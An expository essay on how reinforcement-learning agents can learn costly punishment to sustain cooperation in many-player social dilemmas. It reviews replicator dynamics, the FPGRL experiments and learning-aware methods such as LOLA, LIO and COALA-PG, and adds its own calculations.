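This qualifies a well-known negative result from *Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001), that pro-social behaviour does not emerge in the long run unless reputation plays a part. The paper studies a two-player game in which each player can give the other a gift and then fine the other for giving nothing. Its replicator equations are the two above if donors and punishers are separate populations, g is the cost of giving, p is the fine and k is the cost of fining. The result holds for a population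 that small disturbances keep hitting, since each disturbance lowers y and nothing raises it. But an undisturbed population that starts in the right region ends in cooperation.

Punishing can survive under replicator dynamics even though it never earns more than not punishing. By a standard theorem, replicator dynamics eliminates strategies that earn strictly less than some alternative against everything the others might do. Punishing is only weakly dominated, because punishers and non-punishers earn exactly the same in a population that never defects, so the theorem doesn't apply. Sigmund and colleagues also show that a simplified ultimatum game is a special case of their punishment game, and in Gale and colleagues' noise-free simulation, responders who refused low offers survived for the same reason.

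### The plain gradient on a sigmoid policy

Now suppose that each agent stores one number for x and one for y, converts both with a sigmoid, and follows the ordinary gradient. Each slope then picks up the squared factor familiar from Russell and colleagues:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2(1-x)^2(p\,y - g), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -k\,y^2(1-y)^2(1-x)$$

Near full cooperation, defection now shrinks only as 1/t. Total defection over time therefore grows without limit, as it does when exploration shrinks at that rate, so y must eventually fall to the threshold.

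The exact argument again divides one equation by the other. Rearranged, the result is

$$\frac{p\,y - g}{y^2(1-y)^2}\,dy = -\frac{k}{x^2(1-x)}\,dx$$

The integral of the left side from the starting value of y down to g/p is finite, while the integral of the right side up to x = 1 is infinite. The two integrals must be equal, so y reaches g/p while x is still below 1. Every start with both policies strictly between 0 and 1 therefore ends in defection, however little punishing reduces the punisher's payoff.

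How long this takes depends strongly on the cost. The table below again uses a start at x = y = 0.5 and a step size of 0.01.

| Punishment cost k | Highest level of cooperation | Updates until y falls below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | about 310 |
| 1 | 0.96 | about 8,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.9993 | about 680,000 |
| 0.1 | within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1 | more than 10¹⁹ |

At k = 0.5, cooperation takes about 1.5 million updates to fall back to one half. At k = 0.1, collapse is mathematically certain, but no training run will ever reach it, because a computer doing a billion updates a second would need more than 300 years to bring punishment down to the threshold.

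The three ways of learning compare as follows. The last column assumes k = 0.1 and that exploration keeps defection at 1%.

| What the learner follows | Factor on each slope | How defection fades | Break-even k | Updates until y falls below 0.2, with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the probability itself | 1 | reaches zero | 1.8 | about 29,000 |
| Natural gradient (replicator dynamics) | x(1 − x) or y(1 − y) | exponentially | about 1.39 | about 134,000 |
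| Plain gradient on a sigmoid policy | the same, squared | like 1/t | none | roughly 600,000 |

Under all three methods, steady exploration turns lasting cooperation into temporary cooperation. The times in the last column aren't a ranking of the methods, because a step size of 0.01 changes the probabilities less when a factor multiplies the slope, and a programmer could choose a larger step size.

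Real learners follow noisy, sampled estimates of the average gradient. Russell and colleagues calculate the effect of this noise for softmax learners. When a policy is above one half, the noise adds a small average push back towards one half, which slows the disappearance of defection. This push grows with the square of the learning rate, while the gradient step grows in proportion to it, so a small learning rate keeps the effect small.

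In all these calculations, a weak gradient means slow learning, so punishment can last a long time when it barely reduces the punisher's reward. The learners that 't Hoen and colleagues simulated do not slow down in this way, because the size of their updates does not depend on the size of the gradient.

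## The 2008 experiment: myopic and foresighted learners compared

't Hoen and colleagues compared two kinds of learner. One predicts how its neighbour will react to punishment. The other, which they call myopic, assumes that the neighbour won't react at all, and in this game it is a naive learner. When either kind moves towards punishing less, it cuts its punishment policy by 1% of its current value, even if punishing barely lowers its payoff.

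As in the earlier exploration example, every learning rate was 0.01, punishing reduced an agent's reward by 0.1, and the punishment threshold was 20%. Group sizes ranged from 4 agents to 256, the most that the computer's memory allowed. Each agent's reward under full cooperation increased linearly with group size, from 1 for 4 agents to 30 for 256.

The study does not list the other payoffs. If a cooperator's reward is proportional to the number of others who cooperate, one agent's cooperation adds about 0.33 a round to the reward of each of the others in a group of four, and about 0.12 in a group of 256. An agent that gives up 0.1 to punish then recovers the loss if the punishment produces 0.3 extra rounds of cooperation in the small group, or 0.85 in the large one. An agent that could foresee its neighbour's reaction would probably have good reason to punish in either group.

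Most of the experiments used the ring. Others used a wider watch, in which each agent observes several neighbours and can punish all those that defect, at 0.1 each. In a third version, the "spite" model, an agent can respond to a defection only by penalising the whole group, including the cooperators and itself. The idea came from the evolutionary model by Boyd and colleagues, in which cooperation rose considerably when agents could also punish those who had failed to punish.

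### Two-player forerunners

The foresighted learner grew out of StrOPM (Strategic Opponent Policy Modeling), an algorithm for two players. *Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2005) introduced StrOPM and tested it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 0.35, and mutual defection gave each 0.1. If only one player defected, the defector got 0.5 and the cooperator got 0.

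A StrOPM agent had a separate policy for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so it could retaliate by defecting. It tracked how the opponent's policy had changed over the past ten rounds and assumed the trend would continue. It looked four rounds ahead before adjusting its own policy.

Two StrOPM learners reached mutual cooperation and learned something close to tit-for-tat. The same program ended in mutual defection when its prediction was switched off. StrOPM did less well against M-Qubed, a learning algorithm by Crandall and Goodrich. The two often took turns defecting, which gave each an average payoff of 0.25.

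A method that needs a separate policy for every possible outcome becomes unmanageable as the number of players grows. A round has four possible outcomes with two players, 1,024 with ten, and about 10⁷⁷ with 256. Even so, 't Hoen, Bohté and La Poutré claimed in *Strategic farsighted learning in competitive multi-agent games* (2006) that a generalised version scaled from the two-player dilemma to larger ones resembling the tragedy of the commons. But in the 2008 study, 't Hoen and colleagues write that the earlier algorithms worked only in small groups, and that larger groups increasingly fell into universal defection.

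### How FPGRL works

FPGRL, the foresighted learner of 2008, avoids this explosion because its cooperation and punishment policies do not depend on earlier rounds. Only the punishment policy is foresighted. The cooperation policy follows an ordinary policy gradient, because earlier work on the cooperation policy alone had produced only limited cooperation in large groups. FPGRL agents therefore respond to being punished just as naive learners do, but unlike naive learners, they have a reason to punish.

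Take agent K again, which watches L. In each round, K updates its punishment policy in four steps:

1. K updates a moving average that estimates L's cooperation policy. If L cooperated, the estimate moves 1% of the way towards 1, and if L defected, 1% of the way towards 0. K also keeps a moving average of its own reward for each combination of actions.
2. K predicts L's next cooperation policy by continuing the trend of the last ten rounds. It makes one prediction for punishing and another for not punishing.
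3. K uses these predictions to compare the expected reward from punishing slightly more, slightly less or the same amount.
4. K makes the change with the highest expected reward. To punish more, it moves its punishment policy 1% of the way towards 1, and to punish less, 1% of the way towards 0.

Write $\hat{x}_t$ for K's estimate of L's cooperation policy at round t, and $n_a$ for the number of the last ten rounds in which K took action a, which is either punishing or not punishing. The prediction in step 2 is

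$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \hat{x}_t + \frac{\hat{x}_t - \hat{x}_{t-10}}{10} \cdot \frac{n_a}{10}$$

Suppose the estimate has risen from 0.50 to 0.55 in ten rounds, or 0.005 a round, and K chose to punish in eight of them. The formula predicts that L's cooperation policy will be 0.554 if K punishes more and 0.551 if it punishes less. In the four-agent game, L's cooperation adds about 0.33 to K's payoff, so this difference adds 0.001. Punishing more rather than less lowers K's payoff by only about 0.00045, so K punishes more.

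The naive learner runs the same program, except that the prediction in step 2 always equals the current estimate, so K expects L to behave the same way whatever K does. K no longer expects the gain of 0.001 from punishing, but punishing still lowers its payoff, so K punishes less. Because the two learners are otherwise identical, the difference in punishment comes from the change in prediction.

The prediction is crude because K divides the whole change in L's behaviour between punishing and not punishing according to how often K did each. It doesn't compare how L changed after a punishment with how L changed after an unpunished defection. If K had punished in only two of the ten rounds, it would attribute four times as much of the improvement to not punishing as to punishing, even if the two punishments had caused all of it.

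When L's cooperation is falling, an agent that rarely punishes makes the opposite mistake. It attributes most of the decline to not punishing, so it starts to punish more. Punishing more is the right response, but the agent would do the same even if punishment had no effect on L.

### Four agents in a ring

The naive learners stopped punishing and then all defected, while the FPGRL agents reached a high level of cooperation and stayed there. 't Hoen and colleagues say that the naive result was representative of every version of the game and every group size, and typical of any learner that follows the gradient of its immediate reward.

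FPGRL then ran from ten starting points, with both policies at 0, both at 0.1, and so on up to 0.9. Every plotted run ended in cooperation. The agents typically punished more than necessary at first and then cut back, settling near full cooperation with a punishment policy of about 0.5.

This is good evidence that FPGRL does not depend on a lucky starting point. But the two policies always started at the same value, so the test leaves out groups that cooperate a lot and rarely punish, which is the state naive learners pass through just before they collapse. The paper also doesn't show naive learners from the same ten starting points. With the exact gradient and the payoffs used earlier (g = 1, p = 5 and k = 0.1), naive learners would reach full cooperation from seven of the ten.

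The punishment policy's resting point of 0.5 is a little odd. The paper's explanation is that agents stop reducing punishment when cooperation drops and they lose more from the drop than they would from punishing. But a 20% chance of punishment is supposed to be enough to sustain cooperation, so cooperation shouldn't drop until the punishment policy is far below 0.5.

The way K divides up changes in L's behaviour may be part of the explanation. Whenever K's estimate of L's cooperation falls, as it does after a random defection, K attributes more of the fall to whichever response it has used more often. It then does less of that, which moves its punishment policy towards 0.5 from either side. (When the estimate rises, the effect is reversed, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

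### Why every naive group collapsed

The paper attributes the collapse to the negative gradient on punishing. This does not fully explain it, because naive learners that follow the exact gradient can establish full cooperation at this cost before their punishment fades. The fixed step may explain the rest, but this is an interpretation of the published algorithm that the paper does not discuss.

Under the exact gradient, K's punishment policy hardly falls once L nearly always cooperates. Under the fixed step, it keeps falling. As long as K expects punishing to cost it anything, punishing less comes out best, and K multiplies its punishment policy by 0.99. Starting from 0.5, the policy reaches the threshold of 0.2 after n rounds, where

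$$0.5 \times 0.99^n = 0.2, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.4}{\ln 0.99} \approx 91$$

This takes 91 rounds whether L defects half the time or one time in a thousand. Even if L stopped defecting, K would keep cutting back. A moving average that starts below 1 approaches 1 but never reaches it, so K always expects a little defection.

The table below shows what happens on average if the cooperation policy moves by the same kind of step.

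| Round | Cooperation policy x | Punishment policy y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 92 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The study describes the cooperation policy only as following a standard policy gradient, so its steps may have been different. This wouldn't prevent the collapse. If the policy followed the exact gradient, with g = 1 and p = 5, cooperation would be complete after about 53 rounds. Punishment would still fall below the threshold about 40 rounds later, and cooperation would then decline.

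The 2008 experiment kept the step size constant because of an argument that 't Hoen and colleagues made in 2005. They argued that a learner whose steps shrink over time is easy to exploit, because it eventually reacts too slowly to an opponent that keeps adapting. A learner with constant steps can still settle by choosing to leave its policy unchanged. But that choice never looks best to a naive learner with a punishment policy above zero, because punishing less always looks slightly better.

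If the fixed step is the cause, the experiment is strong evidence about this naive learner but weaker evidence about gradient learners in general. The plot of the four-agent comparison covers 30,000 rounds, and in the earlier exploration example, exact-gradient learners kept punishment above the threshold for nearly that long. Repeating the comparison with steps proportional to the gradient would show how much of the collapse comes from the fixed step.

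### Larger groups

In the ring, FPGRL groups of up to about 20 agents cooperated almost fully. Cooperation declined slowly in larger groups but was still high with 256 agents, although each agent could observe and punish only one other.

The 2008 paper suggests that noise in the rewards is the reason. Another possible reason is that L's cooperation is worth less to K in a larger group, so K has less to gain from punishing. But most of that fall in value happens in groups that still cooperated well. Under the same assumption about payoffs as before, the value drops from 0.33 with four agents to about 0.15 with 20, and then only to 0.12 with 256.

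Noise therefore looks like the better explanation. K has to learn from its own rewards that punishing lowers its reward by 0.1. If half of the agents cooperate, K's estimate of this reduction is typically off by about 0.02 with four agents and about 0.09 with 256, nearly as much as the reduction itself.

Watching more neighbours restored full cooperation in the group of 256. The experiment compared agents that watched one, three or ten others. (The middle setting is three in the paper's text and the plot's legend, but five in the caption.) Individual agents learned to punish less when several of them shared the task.

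Agents also learned more slowly when they watched ten others instead of one, and cooperation fell further at the start before it recovered. This may be because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. When half of the agents defect, an agent that punishes every defection it sees loses 0.5 a round if it watches ten others and 0.05 if it watches one.

In the spite model, cooperation first fell almost to zero in large groups, probably because cooperating no longer protected an agent from penalties. In a large group somebody nearly always defects at first, so an agent may lose about as much when it cooperates as when it defects, and it can learn little from its rewards about which is better.

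The agents eventually learned to cooperate, and much faster than with the wider watch. 't Hoen and colleagues take this as a sign that punishing everyone sends a strong signal to the whole group. But they doubt the method is practical, because the initial fall gets worse as the group grows.

It is hard to judge how reliable these results are because the authors do not report how many times they ran each experiment or how much the outcomes varied. Most of the curves for larger groups show an average over all the agents in a group, which smooths out differences between agents and can't show how often a whole group fails to cooperate. The 2005 experiments were better in this respect because their results were averaged over 50 runs.

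The cost and the penalty were also chosen because they worked well. The paper reports that agents effectively ignore punishment if its cost is too high and its penalty too weak, and that a very low cost or a very harsh penalty practically forces them to cooperate. FPGRL therefore succeeds within some range of costs and penalties, but the paper does not give the limits of that range.

### Foresighted agents among themselves

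All the agents in a group used the same algorithm, an arrangement called self-play. The researchers chose it because no other learning algorithm available at the time reliably solved the many-player dilemma, and because they thought punishment could work only if all the agents were sufficiently foresighted.

The second reason is overstated, at least for the agent being punished. FPGRL's own cooperation policy uses ordinary gradient learning, and punishment works on it. An agent in the ring needs a foresighted watcher.

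Suppose agent 1 in a four-agent ring is a naive learner and the other three use FPGRL. Agent 1 should learn to cooperate, because agent 4 still punishes it. But agent 1 stops punishing agent 2, and agent 2 then learns to defect. Agents 3 and 4 still have foresighted watchers and should keep cooperating, so one naive learner produces one defector. If each agent had ten watchers, nine could make up for a naive one.

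A more serious problem arises when L's policy never changes. The predicted effect of punishing is then zero, and FPGRL behaves exactly like the naive learner. The paper presents this as a strength, because punishing an opponent that can't learn is a waste. But it also means that an agent could keep defecting, accept the penalties for a while, and go unpunished once the other agent stopped punishing it.

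## Learning-aware methods since 2018

FPGRL estimates how a neighbour will react to punishment by extending a ten-round trend. If the neighbour learns by policy gradient, this estimate is unnecessary because the neighbour's next policy update follows from its own rewards. A learning-aware agent calculates that update and how the agent's own behaviour would change it.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness". They believed no earlier method was designed to shape what other agents learn, although the CWI algorithms had a similar aim.

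### LOLA in the punishment game

Where a naive learner considers only the other agent's present policy, a LOLA agent raises the reward it expects after the other's next update. If K uses LOLA and assumes that L is a naive learner with learning rate α, K's update is

$$\theta_K^{\text{new}} = \theta_K + \delta\left[\frac{\partial V_K}{\partial \theta_K} + \alpha\,\frac{\partial V_K}{\partial \theta_L}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_L}{\partial \theta_K\,\partial \theta_L}\right]$$

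Inside the bracket, the part before the plus sign is the naive gradient. The part after it is the shaping term, which multiplies K's gain from a change in L's policy by K's influence on that change. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses, K treats L's step as a function of K's own policy, so K can influence that step.

In the ring, L's slope for cooperating is $p\,y_K - g$, so K's influence on it is simply p. When L cooperates, K gains a benefit b, and it also saves the $k\,y_K$ that it would have spent on average to punish a defection. The gradient on K's punishment policy becomes

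$$-k\,(1-x_L) + \alpha\,p\,(b + k\,y_K)$$

This formula and the ring calculations below are original, not published results. They use b = 1 (half the benefit in the four-agent example), p = 5, α = 0.01 and both policies at 0.5.

| Punishment cost k | Naive gradient | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.0525 | +0.0025 |
| 5 | −2.5 | +0.175 | −2.325 |

When punishing lowers K's payoff only slightly, the benefit just exceeds the loss and K learns to punish more. When punishing lowers K's payoff a lot, the loss is about 14 times the benefit.

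But this comparison includes L's extra cooperation for only one round, and L's policy stays changed for longer. If K counts the benefit over n rounds, the shaping term is n times as large. At k = 5, punishing is then worthwhile if n is at least 15, or at least 12 with b = 2.

This gradient depends on the penalty p, unlike the naive gradient. A harsher punishment changes L's behaviour faster, so it gives K more reason to punish.

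LOLA's original form leaves out a smaller effect, which is anticipating the other agent's step. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, distinguishes this from shaping that step. If L is about to defect less, K will have less to punish, so a policy of punishing more will reduce K's payoff by less than it seems. In the ring, anticipation adds $\alpha k(p\,y_K - g)$ to the gradient, which raises the totals in the table only to 0.004 and −2.25.

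### What happens to the group

K's punishment policy rises whenever L defects less often than

$$\frac{\alpha\,p\,(b + k\,y_K)}{k}$$

With $y_K$ at 0.5, that limit is 52.5% at k = 0.1 and 3.5% at k = 5. A group that starts with both policies at 0.5 therefore reaches full cooperation at k = 0.1 without any decline in punishment. At k = 5, cooperation peaks at about 0.6 and then collapses, much as it does among naive learners.

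Learning awareness also changes what happens after the group reaches full cooperation. Among naive learners at k = 0.1, exploration slowly lowers punishment to the threshold of 0.2, and cooperation then collapses. Punishment among LOLA agents would decline in the same slow way if they took into account that L's cooperation has a maximum. While $y_K$ is above the threshold, L already cooperates fully, so extra punishment would not make L cooperate more at its next step.

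The difference comes when $y_K$ drops below 0.2. L then starts to cooperate less, K can influence it again, and the shaping term returns at about 0.051. The pressure from exploration, at 1% defection, is only 0.001. K's punishment policy therefore goes back up, and the group stays close to full cooperation. (The formula by itself ignores the upper limit on cooperation and would push punishment all the way to 1.)

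Learners that reach universal defection still get stuck there. L starts to cooperate only when K's punishment policy exceeds 0.2, so a small increase from zero lowers K's payoff without making L cooperate.

### LOLA's results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly on the iterated prisoner's dilemma in which their naive learners had mostly defected. In that game, a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

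Across 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 for mutual cooperation. Their behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs. LOLA agents that estimated the gradients from sampled games did slightly worse, averaging −1.17.

A separate comparison put different learners against each other:

| Pair | Average reward per round |
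|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 each |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 for LOLA, −1.54 for the naive learner |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 each |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever method its partner uses. A naive learner also gains from having a LOLA partner, though less than the partner does. Foerster and colleagues then tested an agent that assumes its opponent is using LOLA. It averaged −1.17 against a LOLA agent, so the added complexity did not help.

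They also trained neural networks on the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this share fell to around 60% when they had to infer the other player's policy from its actions.

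### Where LOLA goes wrong

That drop reflects one of LOLA's main weaknesses, which is that its standard form needs direct access to the opponent's policy parameters. A real competitor would rarely allow this. It is less of a problem in the ring, because K can estimate L's cooperation policy by watching L. But K also needs an accurate estimate of how fast L learns. If L learns half as fast as estimated, the true gradient at k = 0.1 is −0.024 instead of +0.0025, and K loses more by punishing than it gains.

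Looking only one step ahead is another weakness, as the expensive case showed. Hutter notes that an agent can in effect look several steps ahead by assuming that its opponent has a much higher learning rate.

LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. According to the same paper, LOLA can also move away from stable resting points of the game.

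Hutter illustrates the damage with the tandem game, in which two players each choose a number. Each player's payoff is twice its own number minus the square of the sum. Naive learners settle on numbers that add up to 1, for a combined payoff of 0. LOLA agents each raise their number because they predict that the other will lower its own. With a learning rate of 0.1, Hutter's formula gives a sum of about 1.31 and a combined payoff of −0.82.

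Something similar can happen in the ring, because LOLA also changes K's cooperation policy. K's watcher, M, loses k every time it punishes K. If M is naive, K can teach it to stop punishing by defecting more. This adds the following term to K's gradient for cooperating:

$$-\alpha\,p\,k\,(1-x_K)$$

At k = 0.1, the term is −0.0025, against an immediate slope of 1.5. At k = 5, with effects counted over the 15 rounds that make punishing worthwhile, it is −1.875, which outweighs the slope. By these equations, K and every other agent then learn to defect, because each expects its watcher to stop punishing. If the agents applied foresight only to punishment, as FPGRL does, the same starting point would lead to full cooperation.

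*LOQA* (2024), which presents a later learning-aware algorithm, lists several attempts to fix LOLA. COLA tries to remove LOLA's false assumption about the opponent. POLA, from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, rebuilds LOLA's update using the proximal point method, an optimisation technique. SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping) combines LOLA with a more stable rule that anticipates the opponent's step without trying to shape it.

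### Paying others to cooperate

An agent can also influence what others learn by rewarding them. Yang and colleagues designed an agent that does this, called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). It has an ordinary policy for playing the game and a separate incentive function that sets how much reward to give each of the other agents for their actions.

Training alternates between playing and learning:

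1. The agents play an episode and receive payments from one another.
2. Each recipient updates its policy, counting the payments as part of its reward.
3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its incentive function to raise its own reward in the new episode, minus a charge for what it paid out in the earlier one.

The payer makes the last adjustment by differentiating through the recipient's update. It calculates how a slightly larger payment would have changed the recipient's policy, and how that change would have affected the payer's own reward. LIO measures this effect more accurately than LOLA because it uses the recipient's actual update instead of a predicted one.

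LIO agents solved the Escape Room game, coming close to the best possible total in both versions (9 with two players and 8 with three). Ordinary agents that could reward others had succeeded only sometimes. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, one agent learned to clean while the other harvested apples and rewarded it.

For the prisoner's dilemma without memory, Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. If K pays L $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting, L's cooperation policy changes in proportion to

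$$\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$$

Each of K's updates raises $\eta_C$ and lowers $\eta_D$, so L eventually learns to cooperate. L's learning depends only on the difference between the two payments, so a fine of 1 for defecting would affect L as much as a payment of 1 for cooperating. But LIO can't impose fines because its incentives can't be negative.

The proof also leaves out the cost of giving incentives, as did the prisoner's dilemma experiments. In other games, Yang and colleagues found that results were sensitive to the weight on this cost. If the weight was too large, incentives fell to zero before the agents had learned what incentives could achieve. They set the weight to 0.0001 in Cleanup. In the Escape Room, they kept it at 1 but gave the cost a learning rate one tenth of that for the benefit.

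LIO is therefore good evidence that learning-aware agents can find useful incentives, but weaker evidence that they will accept the full loss of reward from providing them.

Learning awareness does not make an agent fair either. When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent learned to defect while its partner cooperated.

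### Learning awareness without second derivatives

LOLA and LIO both require knowledge of how the other agent learns. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this requirement by treating the other agents' learning as part of the environment. Their algorithm, COALA-PG, trains an agent on long sequences of episodes, and naive opponents update their policies between episodes. The agent remembers the whole sequence so far.

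Over a sequence long enough for an opponent to learn, an action that changes what the opponent learns also changes later rewards. An ordinary policy gradient can capture this effect from experience. The method does not need second derivatives or access to the opponent's policy or learning rule. Meulemans and colleagues prove that its estimate of the gradient is correct on average.

The main complication is that real learners update on a batch of games played in parallel. If the batch contains B games, COALA-PG credits an action in one of them with

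$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\text{later rewards in the same game and episode} + \text{rewards from all } B \text{ games in later episodes}\right)$$

and adds up the resulting gradients over the whole batch.

Suppose K and L play 16 games at once in the ring, and L averages its update over all of them. A punishment in one game changes L's next policy by only a sixteenth as much as before, but L then uses that policy in all 16 games. If K credits the punishment with later rewards from all 16 games, the batch size cancels out and the gradient at k = 0.1 is still +0.0025. If K counts only later rewards from the same game, the gradient is about −0.047 and K stops punishing.

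M-FOS, an earlier algorithm by Lu and colleagues, has the same bias because it overweights the current episode by a factor of B. When Meulemans and colleagues trained neural networks on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with batches of 16 games, groups using COALA-PG learned to cooperate, but groups using M-FOS ended in defection.

### From extortion to cooperation

COALA-PG agents initially learned to extort rather than cooperate when they trained only against naive learners. An extorting agent makes cooperation the other player's best choice while keeping most of the gains for itself.

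Meulemans and colleagues show that the learned policies closely resemble a family of strategies that Press and Dyson described in 2012. As an example, mutual cooperation could pay each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner −1. One extortion strategy in the family cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The partner earns 0.6 a round by always cooperating and nothing by always defecting, so a naive learner learns to cooperate, and the extortioner earns 1.2 a round.

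When two extortioners meet, each one's policy rewards the other for cooperating more. Training them against each other turned extortion into mutual cooperation.

This process doesn't start in a group of only learning-aware agents. They don't see one another learn during a sequence of episodes, so they have no evidence that their behaviour could change what the others do. In the experiments, such groups ended in defection, while mixed groups, in which three quarters of the opponents were naive, learned to cooperate.

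Naive opponents give a learning-aware agent a reason to abandon pure defection. Meulemans and colleagues found that when the agent started from pure defection, the gradient was zero for every part of the policy except the probability of cooperating after the agent had defected and the other player had cooperated. Raising this probability teaches naive learners that cooperation brings higher rewards. As the learning-aware agents become more responsive, they also begin to reward cooperation from one another.

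The same account explains LOLA's mixed record. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts with the opponent's actual policy. When it simulates a few updates, this learner still resembles the real opponent, and two LOLA agents learn to cooperate. When it simulates 20, the learner becomes much easier to exploit than the real opponent, so each agent tries to extort the other and both do badly. Adding the ordinary gradient against the opponent's actual policy improved the agents' results.

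### Learning within an episode

Meulemans and colleagues needed naive learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, from the same group at Google, instead makes every agent partly naive. Its agents are sequence models, which can adapt to an opponent during an episode without changing their weights. This fast adaptation makes them open to extortion, and slower weight updates teach them to extort others.

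Each agent played half of its 100-round episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed, randomly chosen strategy. It was not told which kind of opponent it faced and had to infer this from the opponent's moves. With this training, two standard-style learning algorithms converged to cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

The researchers also ran two variations to find out what led to cooperation. They removed the fixed strategies in one and told agents who their opponent was at the start of each episode in the other. Agents ended in mutual defection both times, which suggests that they cooperate only if they first have to learn how to adapt.

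The paper presents this as a possible route to cooperation among agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. These models already adapt to what they read and have varied training. But the experiments used small networks and a single two-player game, so they don't show whether language models would cooperate for the same reason. The paper also groups advantage alignment, a 2024 method by Duque and colleagues, with LOLA as an approach that explicitly models the other agent's update.

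A related correction does not require access to other agents' policies. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study a game in which two agents share one key. Each needs it to open its own door, and both earn a further reward if both doors open. An agent should therefore drop the key after using it, but its partner can't see that it dropped the key.

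Every standard algorithm tested initially earned this shared reward less often than random play. Simple policy-gradient agents began to succeed once their input included their own previous action, and a learning-aware correction made their results more consistent. Learning to drop the key resembles learning to punish, since the agent benefits only through another agent's later behaviour. But the agent loses nothing by dropping the key, so the correction doesn't have to overcome an immediate loss.

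### Which tests included costly punishment

In most of these tests, an agent could retaliate only by defecting, which raises its own reward in that round, as it does in tit-for-tat. LOLA adds a reason to return cooperation, even though doing so means giving up an immediate gain. Its success shows that a shaping term can overcome a short-term loss, but not that the term will sustain punishment that lowers the punisher's own reward by a given amount.

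| Study | Response available against a defector | Immediate effect on the agent that responds |
|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues; *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* | Defect | Higher reward |
| Yang and colleagues | Withhold payment | Saves the payment |
| Meulemans and colleagues, Cleanup | Freeze the other agent | Uses up a turn |
| Hutter, ultimatum game | Refuse an unfair offer | Loses the offer |

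Yang and colleagues switched off the beam that normally lets players in their version of Cleanup remove one another for a while. Meulemans and colleagues kept a similar action in their simplified version. A player could "zap" an opponent up to two squares away, with a 90% chance of freezing it for five steps. Zapping used up the player's turn but carried no other penalty, and players could zap cooperators as well as free riders.

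COALA-PG agents zapped one another less as training went on, and they shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with other methods. They also taught naive opponents to zap less. Cooperation in this game evidently did not depend on frequent punishment, though the results don't distinguish zaps that punished a free rider from simple attacks.

Some algorithms avoid the problem by making punishment a fixed rule, which the agent can't learn to abandon. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché built agents with separate policies for cooperating and punishing. Each agent uses a statistical test to judge whether its counterpart is following a cooperative learning algorithm. If the counterpart fails the test, the agent punishes it for a limited time and then returns to cooperation.

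Two such agents achieved full cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting was again the punishment. One such agent and a naive learner ended in mutual defection. This is probably because the punishment came in a later episode, and a naive learner credits its actions only with rewards from the same episode.

Hutter's version of the ultimatum game is the closest of these tests to costly punishment in the ring. A proposer divides $10 either equally or 8 to 2 in its own favour. The responder always accepts an equal split but can refuse an unfair one. Refusing costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. Naive responders always become more likely to accept. LOLA responders sometimes become more likely to refuse, because they take into account that refusals will make the proposer fairer.

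This shows that a shaping term can reverse the gradient on a costly punishment. But Hutter plotted only the direction of learning in this game and did not report whether pairs of LOLA agents ended up with fair offers.

SOS responders, like naive ones, always moved towards accepting. To keep learning stable, SOS shrinks the shaping term whenever that term would reverse the agent's overall direction. A responder has only one policy to adjust, so the shaping term could not turn it away from accepting. For the same reason, an agent in the ring that used SOS to learn only its punishment policy would never learn to punish more.

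## Giving agents a reward for punishing

LOLA and similar methods give agents a reason to punish by changing how they learn. A simpler approach keeps the naive learner and changes its reward, so that the agent benefits in the same round it punishes.

### How large the bonus must be

Suppose K receives a bonus, m, each time it punishes a defection. (In the table of nine outcomes, m counted cooperators. From here on it is the bonus.) Punishing still costs k, so K gains m − k, and the slope of its punishment policy becomes

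$$\frac{\partial V_K}{\partial y_K} = (m-k)(1-x_L)$$

If m is greater than k and L sometimes defects, K learns to punish more. K doesn't have to predict L's learning, or even know that L learns.

By the earlier equations for a group of identical agents, such a bonus leads to full cooperation from any starting point, including universal defection, where LOLA agents stay stuck. With g = 1, p = 5, k = 0.5 and m = 0.6, and nobody cooperating or punishing at first, each update raises the punishment policy by 0.001 until it reaches the threshold of 0.2 after 200 updates. Cooperation then starts to rise and is complete about 220 updates later, with the punishment policy at about 0.34. The ring calculations in this section are original.

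Exploration, which wore punishment down before, now strengthens it, because every random defection is a chance for K to earn 0.1.

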